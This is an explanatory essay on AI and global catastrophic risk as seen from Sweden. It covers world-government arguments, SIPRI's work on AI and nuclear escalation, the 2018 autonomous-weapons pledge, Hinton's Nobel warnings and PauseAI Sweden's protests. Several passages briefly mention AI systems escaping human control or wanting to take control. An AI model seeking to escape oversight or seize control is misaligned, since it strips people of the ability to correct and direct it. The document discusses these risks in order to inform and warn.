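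Jebari and Adler draw on three schools of thought about international politics to explain why we might expect such a system. Some realists, who think that states mainly seek security, argue that nuclear weapons make independence too dangerous to keep. The constructivist Alexander Wendt argues that people and states want others to recognise them as equals, and that only a world state can guarantee this. He guesses that it will take about 200 years. Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to strengthen one another until war between states makes no sense. Trade rose from about 25% of the world's output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022, which Jebari and Adler take as a sign that unity is centuries rather than millennia away.

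Thorstad had already considered world unity and thought it would not be enough. A government has reason to protect its own citizens, and China's already has 17% of humanity to protect. A world government would care about everyone, but its incentive would be only about six times as strong as China's, or some twenty times as strong as that of the United States. Jebari and Adler object that a world system works by removing the rivalry that creates the danger, whatever its leaders care about. They seem right about this, because two governments that both strongly want their citizens to live can still end up in an arms race.

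Jebari and Adler say, however, that the size of the fall in risk is hard to predict, and they do not claim that the risk would reach zero. The table shows that almost everything depends on that size. Some dangers would remain under political unity. Harris notes that the risk from bioterrorism grows as people get better at making biological material, and a small group with a laboratory doesn't need a great power's support. An AI system that escapes human control would be a threat under a world government too, though perhaps a less likely one if nobody had been racing to build it. To reach a risk of 0.1% a century, a world system would have to police these dangers well for a very long time.

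The prediction is also shaky. The three schools disagree about what drives politics, so their support can't simply be added together, and Jebari and Adler rely on the members of each school who expect unity. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, thinks that states will never give up power to institutions that stronger states can use against them, and that oceans keep any one country from conquering the rest. On oceans, Jebari and Adler reasonably reply that modern weapons reach much further than the British Empire's navy did, but they rely on the liberals to answer the point about institutions. Because they deal only with extinction, they also leave aside the possibility that a world state becomes a permanent tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition even though humanity survived.

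The paper is best read as a reason to put the chance of a lasting fall well above zero, and in this model a chance of that size is enough to matter.

### Paying for world governance, and for safe AI

László Szombatfalvy, a Hungarian-born investor who made a fortune on the Swedish stock market, also had faith in better world governance. In 2012 he started the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm and gave it about SEK 500 million. Its best-known effort was the New Shape Prize, a competition that offered $5 million for new models of international cooperation against global risks. It drew 2,702 entries from 122 countries, and three entries shared $1.8 million in May 2018. One winning team proposed far-reaching reform of the United Nations, and another entry proposed using AI to help large numbers of people deliberate on world problems.

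The competition showed that there are plenty of designs, but governments have to adopt them, and the UN Charter has not changed since the prize. Jebari and Adler face the same problem, because their argument requires states to give up some of their independence, not just hear good reasons for doing so.

The foundation also publishes reports on global catastrophic risks, which cover AI alongside dangers such as nuclear weapons and climate change. An early report, written with the Future of Humanity Institute in 2015, put the chance of AI permanently destroying civilisation within a century at 0 to 10%, a range that mainly reflects the researchers' uncertainty. The foundation has since backed the Climate Governance Commission, which proposes stronger international institutions for the climate and the environment.

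The Astralis Foundation focuses more directly on AI. Its president, Vilhelm Skoglund, works on projects to promote the "secure and beneficial development" of AI, according to the Foresight Institute's *Vilhelm Skoglund*. He also runs a family office (a firm that manages one family's wealth) and chairs the board of the FROS Foundation, which lists safe AI and global health among its causes. Skoglund therefore has a say over several sources of money. This can speed up grants to a new field that state research councils are slow to fund, but one misjudgement can also affect several funders at once.

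### AI and the nuclear balance

SIPRI, which the Swedish government set up in 1966, is best known for its figures on arms sales and military spending. Its researchers also study how AI could make nuclear war more likely. A nuclear crisis could go wrong even if people make every decision to fire, though much of the public debate about military AI concerns weapons that choose their own targets.

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than half that. Leaders have to decide within that time whether an early-warning alarm is real. AI can sort through satellite and radar data faster than people can, which might give leaders more time to think. It could also give them less, if each side starts to expect the other to act at machine speed.

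Because real attacks are so rare, even a very accurate warning system can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a system examines 10,000 unusual signals a year and wrongly classes one in a thousand as an attack. It is right 99.9% of the time but still raises ten false alarms a year. Developers also cannot train the system on real nuclear missile attacks, since there have been none, so they must rely on simulations and tests. An officer who has seen the system get everything else right may find it hard to overrule.

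AI that finds targets poses a different danger. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack, and states protect that ability by hiding missiles on submarines and moving trucks. If an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each of a country's 50 mobile launchers, independently of the others, about five survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is only 0.5%. If better sensors and AI raise the chance for each launcher to 99%, the chance of destroying all 50 rises to about 60%. A modest improvement in tracking can therefore make a first strike tempting. The country with the launchers may respond by firing sooner in a crisis or by letting junior commanders fire without orders, even if the attacker's AI is much worse than the country fears.

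SIPRI's researchers warned in 2025 that AI in conventional military systems can raise the risk of nuclear escalation even where no AI is connected to a nuclear weapon. Commanders can use AI to summarise a battle and suggest what to do next. A system that recommends strikes on conventional targets, for instance, could pick a radar station that the enemy also uses for nuclear warning. The enemy might then read the strike as the start of a nuclear attack.

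In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise is useful but limited, because it covers only the last step. It would still allow a president to decide alone, in eight minutes, on the basis of a false alarm. In a 2020 report SIPRI recommended that nuclear-armed states be more open with each other about how they use AI and discuss concrete limits on it in their nuclear forces. Such limits could also cover warning and targeting systems, but they would be hard to verify, since an inspector can count launchers but can't easily tell what software tracks them.

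## Public warnings and campaigns: the 2018 weapons pledge, the 2024 Nobel Prizes, effective altruists and PauseAI

SIPRI's proposals for nuclear forces require governments to accept limits on AI. At a conference in Stockholm in July 2018, AI researchers and companies pledged to limit their own work on weapons that kill without a human decision.

### The 2018 pledge

Two of the field's largest conferences met in Stockholm in July 2018: the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and IJCAI-ECAI, a joint meeting of the international and European conferences on AI. On 18 July, Max Tegmark announced a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons at IJCAI-ECAI. The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the pledge. Tegmark, its president, is a physicist who grew up in Stockholm and studied at KTH.

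Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. The pledge argues on moral grounds that machines should not make decisions to kill for which other people, or nobody, would take the blame. It adds a practical argument, that these weapons would make killing easier, less risky for the attacker and harder to trace, and that a single group could start an arms race that no international body can manage.

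More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the day of the announcement, according to *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018). The signatories included Google DeepMind, University College London, the Swedish AI Society and the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Elon Musk, who sat on the institute's board (Fortune, 2018), also signed, as did all three founders of DeepMind. By 4 August the totals had risen to 220 organisations and 2,800 individuals, according to *FLI July, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018). The count stood at 5,218 in August 2026, so more than half of the signatures came in the first few weeks.

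The promise covers only lethal autonomous weapons, which Conn describes as weapons that identify, target and kill a person without anyone making the final decision. That leaves out drones under human control, systems that only shoot down other weapons, and a good deal of other military AI. For example, a program might propose 100 human targets in an hour and require an officer to approve each one. The officer would have 36 seconds per target and might approve them all, but a person would still have made every final decision. A company could sell that program without breaking the pledge, because the pledge doesn't specify how much the person must know or how much time they must have to think.

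Nobody can enforce the pledge. It has no inspections, no penalties and no body to decide whether a product falls under it. It doesn't bind the governments that buy weapons or the companies that didn't sign. The signatories seem to have understood this, since they presented it as a stopgap and asked governments for international laws.

### Google's new policy and the UN talks

Google had made a broader promise in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Its AI principles ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, whether or not a human makes the decision. Google removed that commitment in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika defended the new policy in a blog post, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments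 should work together on national security.

Hassabis had signed the Stockholm pledge. Google's new policy doesn't break the pledge, because a company can work on weapons without making any that choose and kill people on their own. But the change illustrates how weak a voluntary promise is. Google dropped its commitment by editing a web page, when military customers had become more attractive and its competitors were already working with them.

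Governments moved slowly. The parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in December 2016 to begin formal talks on autonomous weapons. By April 2018, 26 countries supported some kind of ban, including China, which wanted to ban the use of such weapons but not their development. The institute later listed 30 countries in favour, and Sweden was not among them. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The UN General Assembly, which needs only a majority, voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 for more consultations, but its resolutions are not binding.

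On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, so any rules would come in late 2028 at the earliest, ten years after the pledge. The governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The decision is at least a first step towards what the signatories asked for in 2018. It is hard to say how much they contributed, since diplomats had already been discussing the subject for years when Tegmark spoke in Stockholm.

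### What the 2024 Nobel Prizes rewarded

Two of the 2024 Nobel Prizes were for work on AI. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared the physics prize for discoveries that made machine learning with artificial neural networks possible. Half of the chemistry prize went to David Baker for designing new proteins with computers. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the other half for AlphaFold2, an AI model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. They have used it to predict the structure of almost all of the 200 million proteins researchers have identified.

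Hopfield's network of 1982 stores patterns in the connections between simple units. Each unit sᵢ is either +1 or −1, and the weight wᵢⱼ between two units is positive if they should agree and negative if they should differ. The network has an energy,

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ (summed over each pair once),

which is low when the units fit the weights. To store the pattern (+1, −1, +1), set each weight to the product of the two units it connects: w₁₂ = −1, w₁₃ = +1 and w₂₃ = −1. The stored pattern then has an energy of −3. Now damage it by flipping the middle unit, to get (+1, +1, +1), which has an energy of +1. The middle unit adds up its weighted inputs, −1 and −1, gets −2, and switches back to −1. The inputs of the other two units cancel out, so they stay as they are. The network has repaired the pattern without searching a list of stored ones.

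Hinton and his colleagues added chance to this design in the 1980s. In their Boltzmann machine, the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−E/T), where T is a "temperature" that sets how random the network is. At T = 1, the stored pattern above is about 55 times (e⁴) as likely as the damaged one. The machine learns by adjusting its weights until states like its training examples become probable, and it can then produce new examples of the same kind. Nobody specifies what each weight should mean. With three weights, a person can work it out afterwards, but today's large models have many billions, which is one reason their developers can't tell what a model will do just by looking at its weights.

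### Hinton's warning in Stockholm

Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. At the Nobel banquet in Stockholm on 10 December 2024, he spent most of a short speech on them. He listed surveillance by authoritarian governments, cybercrime, new viruses and weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill, then said of machines more intelligent than people, "We have no idea whether we can stay in control." He said that companies driven by short-term profits would not put safety first, and called for urgent research on how to keep such machines from wanting to take control. Later that month he told BBC radio that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades. This estimate is his own judgement and does not rest on a calculation that others could check.

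Two other laureates, Hopfield and Hassabis, shared some of Hinton's concerns. Hopfield had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and said after the prize announcement that he found it unnerving not to understand the technology's limits. Hassabis and Hinton had both signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They disagree mainly about who can deal with the danger. Hassabis runs one of the companies that Hinton does not trust to put safety first, and presumably thinks it is better for a careful developer to lead than a careless one.

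In March 2024, Baker helped organise a voluntary agreement in which protein designers promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Like the weapons pledge, the agreement has no penalties, but DNA purchases leave invoices, so a university could check whether its researchers keep to it.

Ellen Moons, a physicist at Karlstad University who chaired the Nobel Committee for Physics, said when announcing the prize that the rapid development of machine learning had raised concerns about the future. She said humans share responsibility for using it safely and ethically. Her message was milder than Hinton's and did not mention that people might lose control of AI.

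Some leading researchers reject the warning. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, who both support it. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) reports that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought people were exploiting fear of AI and might scare the public away from its benefits. Hinton's Nobel Prize doesn't settle the dispute, because the committee honoured his work on neural networks, not his forecasts.

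In 2025 Hinton went further than he had in Stockholm by signing the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement had 134,015 signatures by August 2026, about 26 times as many as the weapons pledge. Hinton has also suggested that people could live with more intelligent machines if the machines had something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, though he concedes that nobody yet knows how to build this. The ban he endorsed is close to what campaigners demanded on the streets of Stockholm in 2026.

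### Effective altruists in Stockholm

Many of the people who organise AI safety work in Stockholm come from effective altruism. Members of the movement usually compare causes by how much is at stake, how few people already work on the problem and how much additional work would help. AI safety scores highly on the first two if one takes the risk of extinction seriously, but the third is the hardest to judge. Effective Altruism Sweden is the national organisation, and the wider Nordic movement held its conference, EAGxNordics, in Stockholm in April 2023.

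Jonathan Salter, a political scientist by training, has directed Effective Altruism Stockholm since 2019. Salter also founded PauseAI Sweden and co-founded AI Safety Collab, according to Chalmers' *AI Ethics* (2025). AI Safety Collab runs courses on the technical and political sides of AI safety, in which small groups discuss readings each week with someone who knows the field. Another group, Stockholm AI Safety, held meetings at Sveavägen 76 in the city centre in 2026.

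Activists call this work field-building, which means finding and training people who may later do research or work on policy. It could matter a good deal in Stockholm, because KTH appears to have no group dedicated to alignment, and interested students may need to find others outside the university. Salter's biography at Chalmers describes AI Safety Collab as "highly impactful", but supporting that claim would take more than a count of people who finish a course. If ten of 100 participants later work on AI safety and seven of them would have done so anyway, the course has added three people. If two others use what they learned to get jobs making models more powerful, the net benefit is smaller and might be zero or negative. Organisers could estimate these numbers by asking applicants about their plans, then comparing those who got a place with similar people who did not.

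### PauseAI Sweden and its demands

PauseAI Sweden, the Swedish branch of an international volunteer movement, wants to stop the development of the most advanced AI systems until developers can make them safe. In October 2024 the international organisation proposed a pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 (PauseAI, 2024). Companies have since gone far beyond that level, so the threshold is out of date, but the idea behind it still applies to future systems. PauseAI thinks that individual countries, above all the United States, can start now, but it wants a global agreement because it thinks none will hold back for long unless the others do too.

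For Sweden, this means mostly diplomatic work. No Swedish company trains frontier models, and even Lovable relies on outside developers for its main models, so a purely Swedish pause would stop almost nothing. Sweden could press for an agreement in the EU and the UN, where it might have some influence as one of many countries. Judging by the weapons talks, reaching an agreement could take a decade or longer, and PauseAI fears that advanced AI is developing too quickly to wait that long.

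A pause "until it is safe" also needs a test for when to end it. RegleraAI.nu, a Swedish campaign site that warned voters that the 2026 parliamentary election could be the country's last, also calls for a global pause, but it describes superintelligence as impossible to control. If that is right, superintelligence could never pass such a test and the pause would have to be permanent. PauseAI Sweden's position is easier to defend because it leaves room for research to succeed. It would be stronger if PauseAI Sweden specified what evidence would be good enough.

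### The demonstrations

The first international PauseAI protests do not seem to have included one in Stockholm. An announcement for October 2023 named seven cities, of which Copenhagen was the nearest, and PauseAI's list of protests from May 2023 to February 2024 includes none in Stockholm. On 13 May 2024 there were protests in thirteen countries. Gordon names six of them, including Norway but not Sweden, so it is unclear whether anyone demonstrated in Stockholm that day.

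The earliest announced Stockholm protest was planned for February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. PauseAI's *Next International Protest* listed Stockholm among 18 locations for protests from 7 to 11 February. PauseAI's invitation to the local event, *International Paris AI Summit Protest for AI Safety*, gave the location only as central Stockholm. In it, PauseAI asked the delegates in Paris to work on international agreements and plan bodies with the power to enforce them. PauseAI also listed present dangers such as deepfakes, and named Hinton among those who had warned of "total human annihilation".

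The invitation does not show that the 2025 protest took place. Arbetsvärlden's *Paula, 19, ordnar demonstration mot AI* (2026) describes a demonstration in December 2026 as PauseAI's first. The 2025 protest may never have happened, or it may have been too small for the newspaper and the organisers to count.

On Saturday 5 December 2026, up to 800 people gathered at Medborgarplatsen, a square on the island of Södermalm, according to Johansson's *Hundratals demonstrerade för en AI-paus* (2026) in the newspaper Syre. They wanted Sweden's new government to do more to control the development of AI. The news service Omni put the number at several hundred, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026). PauseAI Sweden had planned a march through the city under the slogan "Control AI – before it is too late!", with speeches by well-known AI researchers.

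That is a large crowd for this movement. More than 300 people marched in London in February 2026, in what PauseAI (2026) called the largest AI-focused protest ever. About 90 came to a rally at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin in November, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026). Even 400 people in Stockholm would have been more than in London, which has about nine times as many inhabitants. Still, 800 people are few compared with the climate movement's crowds in Stockholm in 2019, and a single demonstration is weak evidence of how many Swedes agree.

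Paula Lagos, one of the organisers, is 19 and left school six months before the protest. She joined after seeing a documentary about AI in September and now spends several hours a day on the association. Lagos told Arbetsvärlden that most of the members are middle-aged men who work on AI themselves, and that she is the youngest. The group is therefore hard to dismiss as ignorant of the technology, but it has yet to reach far beyond the industry. Lagos said few people her age seem worried, because they choose their education based on today's labour market.

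Lagos stresses that PauseAI does not want to ban AI in general, and sees much good in it. She worries about the most advanced systems, which criminals could use to attack water and electricity supplies, and which might one day be too intelligent for anyone to control. She also expects employers to replace workers with much cheaper AI, leaving wealth and power with a few people, and thinks trade unions will have to ask how their members can make a living at all. Her concern about jobs gives the movement a way to reach people who find extinction far-fetched. However, a pause would do little to protect jobs if companies could keep using existing models.

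The day before the demonstration, Göran Hådén of PauseAI Sweden argued in *Bred samlingsregering mot AI-hoten* (Syre, 2026) that the risks of AI call for cooperation between Sweden's left and right blocs. This is a sensible aim, since the policy would need to last through several elections.

### Did the safety movement speed up AI?

On 7 October 2025, in an online seminar at Chalmers, Salter criticised the movement he had been part of for twelve years. He argued that many actions by people worried about AI had sped up its development and helped to bring about what they feared.

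A lot of history supports his view. DeepMind's founders met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by an institute that warned about superintelligence. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared what Google would do with DeepMind, and a foundation close to effective altruism gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety then founded Anthropic, with early money from wealthy effective altruists. Each of these laboratories gave the others a reason to hurry. Safety research also had side effects. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success set off a much faster race.

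The best reply is that most of this would have happened anyway. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 for reasons that had nothing to do with extinction. Faster chips came from the market for computer games. Any company could see that a machine able to write and program would be worth a lot of money. Without the worried founders, the same systems might have arrived a few years later from companies with no safety researchers.

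Whether the movement did more harm than good then depends on how the world would have used the extra years. Suppose the safety research from these laboratories cut the risk of a catastrophe from 20% to 15%, but the laboratories also brought dangerous AI forward by five years. The movement then did more good than harm only if five more years of preparation would have cut the risk by less than five percentage points. Nobody knows how much the research reduced the risk or how much the extra years would have. Salter's case is strongest on the founding of rival laboratories, which contributed directly to the race, and weakest on the research, since a training method that makes models do what people want is also useful for safety.

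The 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) disagreed about what mistakes their field had made. Some regretted the support for leading AI companies, which fits Salter's view, while others thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake.

Salter's argument does not count against PauseAI in the same way, because street protests do not train models or fund laboratories. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes argue that public pressure is badly neglected and could make governments much more likely to act. That is plausible, but a campaign can also backfire, because a warning that superintelligence will soon bring enormous power may lead one minister to seek a treaty and another to try to build it first.
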